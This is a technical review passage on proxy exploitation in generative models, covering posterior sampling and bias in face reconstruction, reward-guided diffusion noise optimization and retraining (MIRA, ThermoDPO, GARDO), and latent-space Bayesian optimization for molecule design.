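| 500 cats, 125 dogs | 8 × 8 | 1 | 123 | 71 | 94 |

A single pixel contains almost no information about species, so a perfect sampler would get about 100 cats and 100 dogs wrong. The sampling method came close to this, while PULSE got nearly all of the minority species wrong. The direction of the bias reversed with the training mixture, so the bias was not simply due to dogs being easier to generate. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, posterior sampling satisfied RDP as well as PR and SPE.

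These results qualify the conclusion that the generator caused PULSE's bias. The unbalanced generator introduces the bias, but searching for the best match increases it. With the same generator, at 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 81% of the minority cats into dogs, compared with 56% for sampling.

Sampling made more errors overall than PULSE, as in the 80/20 example. At 8 × 8 pixels, sampling made 129 errors and PULSE made 111 when cats were the minority. When dogs were the minority, the counts were 165 and 124.

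### How much accuracy sampling gives up

Sampling loses only a limited amount of accuracy relative to any other method, provided that the prior is correct. In that case, given the measurements, the true image and a posterior sample are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose another method's answer is within a distance η of the true image with probability 1 − δ. That answer depends only on the measurements, so it is also within η of the sample with probability 1 − δ. By the triangle inequality, the sample is within 2η of the true image with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

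Sampling therefore at most doubles the distance and the chance of failure. In the 80/20 example, picking A fails 20% of the time and sampling fails 32%, below the limit of 40%.

Jalal and colleagues proved a stronger result in their paper on posterior sampling, an *instance-optimality theorem*. Suppose some method recovers signals to within about the noise level σ with probability 1 − δ, using m measurements of any design. Posterior sampling from random Gaussian measurements then gets within a constant multiple of σ, with a failure probability on the order of δ. It needs more measurements than m, but only by a logarithmic factor plus a term of order log(1/δ). "Instance-optimal" means that this holds for each distribution of signals, not just the hardest ones.

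The theorem also covers generators that can produce every image, for which the earlier count of latent dimensions was no help. If N balls of radius η are enough to cover all but a small fraction of the probability, posterior sampling needs on the order of log N measurements.

In experiments on face images with 196,608 values each, sampling was more accurate than maximizing the posterior when there were fewer than about 35,000 measurements with one model, or 40,000 with another. With the first model, maximizing became as accurate as sampling when the researchers chose the optimizer's settings to minimize error on other images. Those settings made the optimizer worse at maximizing the posterior.

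### Why a small group can fall outside the guarantee

The theorem also allows the model's distribution P to differ from the real distribution R, as long as the two are close in Wasserstein distance:

W_p(R, P) = the smallest possible value of (average of ‖u − v‖^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws u from R with draws v from P. With p = 1, this is the average distance that the probability has to move, so moving 1% of it a distance of 5 costs 0.05.

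Suppose that group B makes up 0.1% of real faces, that its faces are at distance 10 from the nearest other faces, and that the model leaves B out but is otherwise perfect. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. For p = 1, the theorem applies up to a distance of about σδ, ignoring constants, and allows about 2δ of reconstructions to fail. With σ = 1 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01, so the theorem applies to this model. About 2% of reconstructions may fail, which is twenty times B's share of faces, so every member of B could get a face from another group without violating the guarantee.

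A stricter version uses W_∞, the greatest distance that any probability mass has to move. Leaving out group B makes W_∞ equal to 10, however small B is. But W_∞ is also large when the model gets the shares of two distant groups wrong by a single percentage point, so a trained generator is unlikely to meet the condition.

If the model gives B a small probability instead of none, then under the theorem from the MRI work, extra random measurements can make up for the low prior. But a 16 × 16 photograph provides no extra measurements, and its pixels are block averages, which none of these theorems cover.

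### When the model's proportions are wrong

Sampling reproduces the model's proportions even when they are wrong. Suppose the model still gives A 80% and B 20%, but the real people behind the blurry input are evenly split. Of 50 members of each group, 40 in A get a face from their own group, but only 10 in B do. Now 10 members of A are given a B face and 40 members of B are given an A face, so PR and SPE fail along with RDP.

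Recent image generators can produce faces in proportions far from the population's. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared neutral faces from eight text-to-image models with estimates for the world's population. In all but the most biased model, between 23% and 74% of the faces would have to change racial category to match those estimates. Only two of the eight models produced a roughly even split between men and women. World population may be the wrong target for a particular service, but a user would still need to know the model's proportions.

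More recent systems make the same kind of error in related tasks. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied nine face-compression models, which store a face in very few bits and then rebuild it. At low bit rates, the models often made dark skin lighter. Diffusion-based decoders had the largest racial gap in preserving skin type but the smallest in preserving eye shape, so no architecture was best for everyone. Ordinary measures of pixel error were almost identical across racial groups and would not have revealed the problem.

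Training on racially balanced photographs helped with one dataset but not with another. Even training only on African faces left a bias toward lighter skin, probably because the darkest skin type was a minority within that group. Training only on faces with the darkest skin type reduced this bias. The grouping problem arises here because a dataset can be balanced by race but unbalanced by skin tone.

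Some of the measured bias came from the classifier, which tended to label dark skin as lighter when Qiu and colleagues only blurred the original photographs. But human annotators saw the change too, and their accuracy on African skin types fell by 32% in a test of one non-diffusion model at its lowest bit rate.

*FLUID* (2025) reports similar failures in a diffusion method that alters faces to hide people's identities. On faces unlike the celebrity photographs in its training data, the method sometimes gave members of minorities stereotypically White features and infants adult ones. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

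Correct proportions would not make any one picture accurate either, because even when a member of group B is given a face from group B, that face may not belong to a real person.

### Samplers that do not sample the posterior

All of the guarantees assume exact posterior sampling, which popular diffusion methods only approximate. A half-denoised image could still become many different clean images, and the exact method would weigh how well each one fits the measurements. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the method that Jin and colleagues modified to reduce hallucinations, checks only how well the average of those images fits. If a half-formed face could still end up in group A or group B, DPS checks the fit of a blend of the two.

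Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, drew 50 reconstructions each from DPS and StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically for sharpening. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR. They concluded that DPS behaves more like a search for the most probable image than like a sampler. StableSR is not an exact sampler either, so the true spread is unknown, but a nearly ninefold difference is hard to dismiss. A user who ran DPS repeatedly might get nearly the same face each time and wrongly conclude that the reconstruction is certain.

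In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared such methods with an almost exact answer. They replaced the prior with a finite set of examples and used Bayes' rule to weight each example by how well it fit the measurements. On small synthetic problems, DPS sometimes missed whole clusters of valid answers or gave them the wrong weights. Two methods that allow for some spread around the average instead returned answers that were common under the prior but contradicted the measurements. This happened even with the exact prior, linear measurements and only one cluster of correct answers.

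DPS has a setting that controls how strongly the measurements influence the image. Tuning it improved the weights in some of these problems, but in others DPS still returned false answers. Setting it too high could make every sample land in one cluster, sometimes a false one.

More careful samplers can do better. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), a new method came closest to the true distribution on handwritten digits and small photographs, while two older methods produced high-scoring samples with little variety. DPS often produced images that the original model would not generate, so it also failed to stay within the learned set.

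## Image generators: how optimization leaves the learned set

Developers also use diffusion models to raise a reward, such as an aesthetic score. *Direct noise optimization*, the method that turned the black duck white, does this without retraining the generator. A diffusion model G turns random noise z into an image. The optimizer adjusts z step by step, as in the search of Bora and colleagues, but each step raises the reward r(G(z)) instead of reducing a measurement error.

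Some samplers use random noise only at the start, while others add fresh noise at every denoising step. Tang and colleagues optimize both the starting noise and the noise added at each step. With 50 denoising steps, the search has about 50 times as many numbers to adjust as it would with the starting noise alone, and in their tests this raised the reward faster. They also prove that, for a smooth enough reward and generator, every small enough optimization step raises the average reward until the gradient vanishes. The theorem covers only the proxy reward, so it does not rule out exploitation.

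A frozen generator can still produce results unlike anything in its training data. Tang and colleagues tested this on a small diffusion model that had learned to produce points on a flat ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the center. They rewarded points for being close to (1.4, 1.4), which is about 2 from the center. The closest point on the ring is about (0.85, 0.85), on the outer edge, but after 1,000 steps every sample had left the ring.

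### Noise the generator never saw in training

During training, the generator receives only noise drawn at random from a normal distribution, and training does not determine what it does with other inputs. The optimizer, however, can choose any input z.

The clearest example is the vector of all zeros. Like the center of PULSE's latent space, it has the highest probability density, but random draws almost never fall near it, so the network was never trained on such an input. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the zero vector and the prompt "black duck", the image contained nothing recognizable.

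PULSE avoided this problem by fixing the length of z, but a vector can have a typical length and still be abnormal. Tang and colleagues drew a quarter of the noise vector at random and repeated it four times. The result had about the right length, but its four quarters were identical, which would never happen by chance, and the image was again poor.

In the brightness experiment, the duck's color changed as the noise became less typical. After around 20 steps, the estimated probability of drawing such noise was close to zero, and the duck looked more blue than black.

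### Penalizing improbable noise

Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for noise that does not look random. They cut z into m short pieces of k numbers each and check two things. The average of the pieces should be close to zero, and their covariance (how much the numbers vary, and whether they vary together) should be close to that of independent draws. For each check, a standard inequality limits the probability that random noise would be at least as far off. If the average has length M, for example, the limit is

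p₁ = 2 exp(−mM²/2k),

or 1 if that is smaller. If z has 10,000 numbers, cut into pairs, an average of length 0.1 gives a p₁ of about 7 in a million, so even a slight shift across the whole vector counts as very unusual. The zero vector passes this check, since its average is exactly zero, but fails the covariance check because its numbers do not vary.

The optimizer then maximizes

r(G(z)) + γ × the average of (log p₁ + log p₂),

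where p₂ is the limit for the covariance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over random shuffles of the numbers in z. Shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so a typical vector should pass however its numbers are ordered.

To provoke the failure, Tang and colleagues asked for black animals while rewarding brightness, and for white animals while rewarding darkness. Over 1,000 random starts, the penalty slowed the optimization slightly but kept the images much closer to the prompt, according to a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Among pictures with almost the same reward, the animals were more often the wrong color without the penalty. With the penalty, the search could produce a black rabbit on a pure white background, which prompting alone could not do. That is close to what someone asking for a bright picture of a black animal would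 want.

The benefit was smaller for three rewards trained on human judgments: the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore. Without the penalty, the noise became untypical much more slowly than under the brightness reward. Tang and colleagues suggest that the Aesthetic Score is itself lower for unnatural images, so producing them raises the reward less. They used a tenth of the earlier penalty strength. When they optimized the Aesthetic Score, the penalty barely changed how fast that score rose, but it stopped the other two from falling.

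The checks can miss noise vectors that are clearly not random. For example, sorting the numbers in a typical noise vector from smallest to largest gives an order that random noise would almost never produce. But the penalty is averaged over random shuffles, which turn the sorted vector back into ordinary noise, so it is no higher than for a typical draw. A search could in principle exploit the arrangement of the numbers without raising the penalty.

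Later methods test more properties of the noise. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) criticizes ReNO, which optimizes noise for one-step generators, because its penalty covers only part of what makes noise Gaussian. The optimized noise often drifts away from Gaussian, and the images get worse. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) replaces the penalty with a correction to every update. It projects the reward gradient onto a set of noise-like vectors, with limits on the strength of each spatial-frequency band. The sorted vector would violate these limits, since nearly all its variation is at low frequencies.

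### Constraining the images instead

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that no restriction on the noise is enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a model with a single number in place of an image. Each step multiplies the number by θ and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. If two starting values are a distance D apart, then after many steps the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is about

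(θ² − 1)D²/(2σ²).

With σ = 1 and D = 0.1, this is about 0.001 when θ is 1.1, but about 50 when θ is 100. So no fixed limit on D guarantees similar outputs for every generator.

This does not quite refute the penalty of Tang and colleagues, which requires z to look like a random draw, not to stay near its starting point. Two random draws normally give different images. But the conclusion is still reasonable, because the noise checks can miss an abnormal vector, and even normal noise will occasionally give a white duck for the prompt "black duck".

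MIRA penalizes the KL divergence between the images that the optimized noise produces and those that the starting noise would have produced. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large diffusion model, so Zhai and colleagues use an approximation. At each denoising step t, the model estimates a vector s, which points in the direction that would make the partly denoised image more probable. They add up σ_t²‖s‖² over all the steps, where σ_t is the amount of noise at that step. Calling the total S₀ for the starting noise and S for the current noise, MIRA minimizes

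−r(G(z)) + β(S₀ − S).

A true KL divergence is never negative, but S₀ − S can be, so a low penalty does not prove that the images have stayed close. Zhai and colleagues leave open how tight the approximation is, but they compared each method's images with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.5, using a separate measure of how much two batches of images differ. The difference was 0.281 for direct noise optimization and 0.063 for MIRA, so the penalty seems to keep the images nearer to the model's usual output.

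MIRA's pictures also showed fewer obvious exploits. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was a high Aesthetic Score, direct noise optimization produced an attractive image with no fly in it. When the reward was for darkness, it produced an almost black picture and lost the white cat from the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat. A variant of MIRA for rewards without gradients reduced the file size of a picture of a blue pig while keeping the pig, whereas direct noise optimization left the image nearly blank.

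#### What the win rates compare

A hundred volunteers compared pairs of images, with "neither" or "both" counting as half a win. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the Aesthetic Score as the reward, MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons against direct noise optimization. On SDXL, a larger generator, with HPSv2 as the reward, it won only 55.75%. It won 63.35% against ReNO on a fast version of SDXL.

Zhai and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. When the Aesthetic Score was the reward, it preferred MIRA's images to those of the unoptimized model 60% of the time. It preferred direct noise optimization's images only 42% of the time, so by its standards that method had made the pictures worse. But the researchers had instructed it to avoid overly vibrant colors, extreme sharpening and unnatural lighting, which are typical faults of direct noise optimization. The human results are better evidence, since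 the volunteers were asked only to weigh faithfulness to the prompt against appearance.

The rewards themselves were very different:

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized model | 5.367 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best of 50 random images | 6.111 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| Direct noise optimization | 9.044 | 0.945 | 1.044 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.805 | 0.894 |

MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score less than a tenth as much as direct noise optimization did, and less than picking the best of 50 random images did. The 80.30% win rate therefore compares lightly optimized images with heavily optimized ones. In earlier tests by Tang and colleagues, direct noise optimization reached 5.754 after one minute, which is higher than MIRA's score. A user could have stopped there, and the MIRA study does not show whether MIRA's images would still have been better than images from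 that point.

The brightness and darkness results are more convincing. MIRA kept about 85% of the gain in both rewards, and GPT-4o still preferred its images in 78% and 64% of comparisons. The penalty seems to have changed how the search raised these rewards as well as how far it went. Under the Aesthetic Score, however, a sampling method called DAS won 62% of comparisons against MIRA when both were given equal time.

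MIRA's restriction is also narrower than the learned set. It keeps the search near the images that one starting noise would produce, so it discourages natural, high-scoring images that look very different. Restarting from new noise would help, but each new attempt would take about five more minutes.

### Training that moves the generator

Noise optimization has to be repeated for every image, so developers who want better images every time usually retrain the generator on the reward instead. Retraining changes the network's weights and therefore the set of images it tends to produce. The retrained model can move away from the original model's learned set even when all its input noise is typical.

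Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) study this in flow-matching models in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. These models are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity that carries noise along a path to an image. They use the term *manifold drift* for retraining that moves some outputs off the original set.

Their main theorem concerns a single training update. If the original set is a smooth surface and the update moves an output partly at right angles to it, every small enough step in that direction takes the output off the surface. For example, on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, a point that starts at (1, 0) and travels 0.1 along the circle moves inward by only 0.005. Suppose an update instead moves the point 0.1 sideways and 0.02 outward. An update ten times smaller moves it 0.002 outward, but over that distance the circle curves inward by only 0.00005.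 The outward movement shrinks in proportion to the update, while the inward curve shrinks with its square, so a smaller learning rate doesn't keep the point on the circle.

The theorem does not establish how often real updates have a perpendicular part. It also idealizes the set, which has no sharp edge. A flow model, like the invertible generators used in reconstruction, can in principle produce every image, so "leaving the set" has to mean moving to images that the original model hardly ever produces.

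Han and colleagues examine FlowDPO, a training method that uses pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected, and measures how well the model predicts the velocity for each. Let Δw be the change in the model's error on the preferred image since training began, and Δl the change on the rejected one. FlowDPO rewards a low value of Δw − Δl. The model can achieve this by reducing its error on the preferred image or by increasing its error on the rejected one. There are many ways to increase that error, and the comparison doesn't require the model to move toward another realistic image.

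### An anchor on the preferred images

The remedy, ThermoDPO, adds the model's error on the preferred image, ℓw, to the loss:

τ log(1 + exp((Δw − Δl)/τ) + exp(ℓw/τ)).

When the temperature τ is low, this loss is close to the largest of 0, Δw − Δl and ℓw. Suppose a model has reduced Δw − Δl to −5, mostly by getting worse at predicting the rejected image, while its error on the preferred image, ℓw, is 2. The loss is then about 2, and the model can lower it only by predicting the preferred image better. Without the ℓw term, the loss would be almost zero and training would have little left to correct.

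Han and colleagues tested a reweighted version on a curved surface in three dimensions. The preferred points lay on two bumps and the rejected ones in a dip between them. After 10,000 training steps, they generated 10,000 points and measured the proportion in the preferred region, the proportion within 0.15 of the surface, and the proportion that met both conditions. The final score is the average of the last two. In FlowDPO, a larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

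| Method | In preferred region | On surface | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% | 0.666 |
| Training on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.858 |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% | 0.899 |

With β = 1, FlowDPO moved 92% of its points into the preferred region but took all of them off the surface. Raising β to 100 kept most points on the surface but left fewer than half in the preferred region. This setting gave FlowDPO its best score, 0.629, compared with 0.899 for ThermoDPO. Continuing to train on only the preferred points scored 0.858, so imitating good examples is enough to get most of the improvement over FlowDPO.

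The mathematical guarantee is limited too. In the original version of ThermoDPO, the loss for a training example is at least the squared distance between the model's reconstruction of the preferred image and the set of real images. This is because the preferred image belongs to that set, so a reconstruction close to it must be close to the set. The guarantee covers reconstructions of preferred training images from partly noised copies, but not the new images that the model makes from pure noise. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call the guarantee pointwise.

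They also retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly in images. ThermoDPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.87 and HPSv3, a human-preference score, from 8.68 to 9.46. FlowDPO with a KL penalty reached 0.92 on text, but its preference score fell to 8.58. Training only on preferred images gave 0.74 on text and 9.59 on preference. These figures are for one setting of how strongly the generator follows its prompt. At a weaker setting, ThermoDPO's average gain across four measures was 4.7%, slightly below the 4.8% for FlowDPO with a KL penalty.

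### Does a KL penalty do more than slow training down?

The usual safeguard in retraining is a KL penalty for departing from the original generator. In a diffusion model, developers typically approximate this penalty by summing the squared differences between the original and retrained networks' predictions at each denoising step.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) gives one reason for such a penalty. Without a limit on retraining, a model gets the highest average reward by always producing the top-scoring image for each prompt. This would happen even with a perfect reward for individual images, so the loss of variety is proxy exploitation only if users also want variety, as they usually do.

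The same work describes practical problems with the penalty. The best strength was about 0.1 for one generator and 10 for another, and each trial took 32 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The penalty also applies equally to all denoising steps, although the early ones determine the composition and the late ones add detail. Jena and colleagues would rather restrict the early steps more, to preserve variety, and the late ones less.

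In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The models learned to draw the objects and leave out the background. When trained on human-preference rewards, they settled into a few styles and colors. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed much the same exploitation once they reached comparable rewards.

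If that is generally true, the penalty has the same effect as early stopping but takes more compute. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports the opposite. Training with a suitable KL penalty reached the same high reward as training without one and preserved image quality, although it took longer. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a different kind of generator. Runs with and without the penalty both scored 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, and the penalized model did significantly better on most of the other rewards.

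A KL penalty should help somewhat when two pictures earn the same reward, because an ideally trained model with the penalty keeps their original relative probabilities. GenEval, for example, gives full marks to a picture with the right objects whether or not it has a background, so the model should remain more likely to generate the fuller scene. The penalty helps less when the exploit scores higher than any natural picture, because the model can then reach that score only through the exploit.

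He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, provide more detailed figures. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy. It ranks each image in a batch by the reward being optimized and by two other reward models, and penalizes those that rank much higher on the first. It also replaces the reference model with the current one from time to time, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

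| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality but scored much lower on GenEval, so that result cannot settle the dispute. GARDO without the diversity credit is a fairer comparison because it scored slightly higher on GenEval than the unpenalized model. It recovered about 60% of the lost HPSv3 score but hardly any of the lost PickScore. Part of that recovery must come from the two extra reward models, which supply information about the proxy's errors that the original generator lacks.

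A KL penalty probably does more than delay exploitation, at least for rewards that natural images can fully satisfy. Liang and colleagues judged the similarity by eye without measuring it, while the opposing evidence includes scores at matched reward. But they observed the problem on GenEval too, so the type of reward cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Differences in penalty strength or training length may explain the rest.

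The answer also depends on how far training goes. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares methods after training each one to an Aesthetic Score of about 6.0, so that no method looks better merely because it optimized less. Its own method, which optimizes the denoising steps in stages, did well on the other measures at that point. It showed little exploitation below a score of 7, but quality began to fall above that. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference reward to GenEval, the backgrounds came back and exploitation started later, but it could still dominate with enough training.

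A generator kept close to real examples can still fail, but less obviously. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator on real videos while optimizing it for a learned reward. Without the real videos, the output blurred within about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100. With them, training continued for 1,000 steps and the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742. Over the same period, a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78, while image quality fell only from 67.91 to 64.23. Individual frames still looked reasonable, but many videos had nearly stopped moving. Real footage includes many still scenes, so this looks more like exploitation within the learned set than a departure from it.

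### Good images outside the set

Staying inside the original set is desirable only if the set contains what users want. Han and colleagues concede that leaving it can help when the original model is weak, but they consider it risky.

He et al. tested such a case by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asking for ten. The original model got the number right 1% of the time. Training with a strong KL penalty raised this to 9%, a weaker penalty to 27%, and no penalty to 28%. GARDO reached 38%, perhaps because its reference model is updated during training. Updating the reference also removes any fixed limit on the total distance from the original generator, so GARDO depends on its extra reward models to detect when the new images are bad.

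## Molecule and engineering design: searching a generative model's latent space

Drug designers, too, want to go beyond their generator's training examples, because a new molecule is only useful if it improves on the known ones in some respect, such as how tightly it binds to a protein. But a search that moves too far from known molecules tends to return ones that nobody could make, or strings that do not describe a molecule.

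A common approach is *latent-space Bayesian optimization*, which Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together from a large library of molecules. The *encoder* turns a molecule into a latent vector, and the *decoder*, which serves as the generator, turns a latent vector back into a molecule. The search then repeats four steps:

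1. Encode the molecules with known property values.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap learned predictor of the property, to their latent vectors.
3. Search the latent space for the vector that the surrogate rates most promising.
4. Decode that vector, test the resulting molecule and add the result to the data.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and a margin of error for each vector. The search uses both, so it sometimes tries vectors with uncertain predictions as well as those with high predicted values.

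An optimizer can exploit either of two proxies in this setup. The surrogate stands in for the test, and the test, which is a computer program in most of this research, stands in for the qualities of a good drug.

### Where errors enter

The surrogate's predictions can be wrong, especially far from the tested molecules. Latent space makes prediction harder because the autoencoder, which learns only to reproduce molecules, may place molecules with very different properties close together.

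The decoder can turn a promising vector into something useless. Many systems write molecules in SMILES, a notation that marks the two ends of a ring with the same digit. "C1CCCCC1" is a ring of six carbon atoms, but "C1CCCCC2" is invalid because neither digit has a match. The decoder may also give different molecules for the same vector. In *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs*, Maus, Moore and colleagues (2022) decoded each of 3,500 vectors 20 times and scored the results from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the scores for a single vector averaged 0.1 with one autoencoder and 0.04 with another.

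The latent space has no edge, so researchers usually confine the search to a box, for example by letting each latent number range from −5 to 5. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (Moss, Ober and Diethe, 2025) argues that a box is the wrong shape. As with PULSE, typical latent vectors lie close to a sphere. In an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions, the encoder placed 95% of 5,000 sampled training molecules within a shell only 0.06 thick. A typical random latent vector in that space has a length of about 11, but a random point in the box from −5 to 5 has a length of about 33. Shrinking the box doesn't solve the problem, because no box can follow the shell without including its nearly empty center.

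### Over-exploration

*Over-exploration* happens when the search enters parts of the latent space that had no training data, where the decoder produces invalid or useless outputs. Restricting the search to the decoder's range does not prevent this, because the decoder's range includes these outputs. The same problem occurs in image generators given atypical noise.

Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, illustrate this with handwritten 3s. They searched for the thickest possible digit, measuring thickness by the sum of the pixel values. An unrestricted search ends in white blobs.

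Their remedy is to skip latent vectors where the decoder is unreliable. They create slightly different versions of the decoder by randomly switching off some of its units, then measure how much the versions disagree:

M(z) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If two versions each give a different molecule a 100% chance, M is log 2, or about 0.69. M is zero if both give the same two molecules a 50% chance each, because their distributions are identical. The search rejects any vector whose M exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile among training molecules.

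Notin and colleagues tested the filter on an autoencoder that generates SMILES strings. The objective was *penalized logP*. LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oil-like solvent than in water, and the penalized version subtracts penalties for being hard to make and for having large rings.

| Search bound | Filter | Valid strings | Best penalized logP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 22% | 4.0 |
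| 5 | Decoder uncertainty | 33% | 4.5 |
| 10 | None | 1% | 3.9 |
| 10 | Decoder uncertainty | 11% | 6.6 |
| 15 | None | 1% | 10.3 |
| 15 | Decoder uncertainty | 5% | 27.6 |

The filter raised both the share of valid strings and the best score at every bound, since fewer invalid strings give the search more chances to find a high-scoring molecule. But at the widest bound, 95% of the strings were still invalid.

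A molecule can also be valid but unstable, reactive or hard to make. In another experiment, the decoder assembled molecules from valid pieces, so all its outputs were valid. Without the filter, the best score was 23.7, but only 1% of the top ten molecules passed a set of rules that chemists use to reject compounds with these problems. With the filter, the best score fell to 8.4, but 89% passed. The filter raised the best score among molecules that passed from 1.2 to 7.7.

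The filter contains no chemical knowledge. It probably worked because the autoencoder was trained on 250,000 drug-like molecules, so keeping the search where the decoder was reliable also kept it near molecules with acceptable structures. Restricting the search to vectors with high prior probability gave a similar pass rate, 82%, but lowered the best score much more, to 3.0.

### Steering the search with LES

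The uncertainty filter can reject a vector, but it does not indicate which way to move. Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, developed a score with a gradient that the search can follow. The Latent Exploration Score, or LES, is

S(z) = −½ log det(JJᵀ),

where J contains the rate at which each part of the decoder's output changes with each latent number. The determinant measures how much the decoder stretches a small region around z. With one latent number and one output, S is minus the logarithm of the slope. It is −2.3 where the slope is 10 and 2.3 where the slope is 0.1. If the decoder squeezes a region together, random latent vectors produce a dense cluster of outputs there. Ronen and colleagues expected a well-trained decoder to put these clusters near its training data.

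Across 22 autoencoders for molecules and arithmetic formulas, a random vector that decoded to something valid had a higher LES than a random invalid one 93% of the time on average. The uncertainty measure ranked such pairs correctly 88% of the time. A simpler score, the probability of the decoder's most likely output, was correct 91% of the time and took about a tenth as long as LES.

Each step of the search combines the direction that most increases the surrogate's rating with the direction that most increases LES, weighted by a constant λ between 0.05 and 0.5. Ronen and colleagues compared seven methods on 30 tasks. "Valid" meant grammatically correct for some tasks and passing chemists' rules for others. The six methods below cover the main alternatives.

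| Method | Average share valid | Average rank of best result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search within a box | 26% | 6.17 |
| Search near the best result so far | 38% | 5.70 |
| Ten gradient steps, no penalty | 55% | 3.15 |
| Uncertainty filter | 64% | 4.17 |
| Output-probability penalty | 59% | 2.76 |
| LES penalty | 62% | 2.15 |

The uncertainty filter produced a slightly higher share of valid outputs than LES overall, but its best results ranked below those of the search with no penalty. Its lead in validity came from the arithmetic formulas, where nearly all its outputs were valid. On the 21 molecule tasks, an average of 52% of outputs were valid with LES, 49% with the filter and 45% with no penalty.

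Most of the improvement over the box search came from taking only ten gradient steps, without any penalty. This more than doubled the share of valid outputs, probably because the search could not go far in so few steps. The LES penalty added another 7 percentage points on average, but it helped little when the decoder was poor. With one SMILES model, it raised the valid share only from 5% to 8%.

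### Separating the surrogate from the generator

Moss and colleagues think the usual method relies on the autoencoder for too much. The autoencoder is meant to generate plausible molecules, but the surrogate also uses its latent space to predict their properties. Other researchers have tried retraining the autoencoder on test results to make its latent space more suitable, which risks overfitting when there are few results.

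In their method, COWBOYS, the surrogate never sees the latent space. It works on *fingerprints*, which are lists of how many times each chemical feature occurs in a molecule. The similarity of fingerprints m and m′ is

m·m′ / (‖m‖² + ‖m′‖² − m·m′).

Identical fingerprints score 1. The fingerprints (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which share two copies of one feature and differ in the others, score 4/(5 + 5 − 4), or 0.67. The surrogate assumes that similar molecules have similar properties. This assumption is often reasonable in chemistry and can work with little data.

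The method begins by testing molecules drawn at random from the generator. After that, it samples latent vectors in proportion to

P(the decoded molecule beats the best score so far) × p(z),

where the surrogate supplies the probability of improvement and p(z) is the autoencoder's prior. This is posterior sampling, with the chance of improvement as the evidence. In principle, one could draw molecules from the generator and keep each one with a probability equal to its chance of improvement. That becomes too slow as the record rises, so COWBOYS moves through the latent space in small random steps that keep vectors close to their typical length. It therefore needs no box.

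Suppose the generator produces molecule A 1,000 times as often as molecule B, while the surrogate gives A a 9% chance of beating the record and B a 90% chance. A search for the molecule with the highest chance returns B, even if B is a strange molecule whose chance the surrogate has overestimated. Exact sampling is still 100 times as likely to return A as B.

Exact sampling also limits how much the surrogate can raise any one molecule's probability. If the generator's molecules have an average 1% chance of beating the record, none can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the generator, because its own chance cannot exceed 100%. The quantilizer with a 1% cutoff has the same limit, but the limit for exact sampling loosens as the record rises and improvements become rarer.

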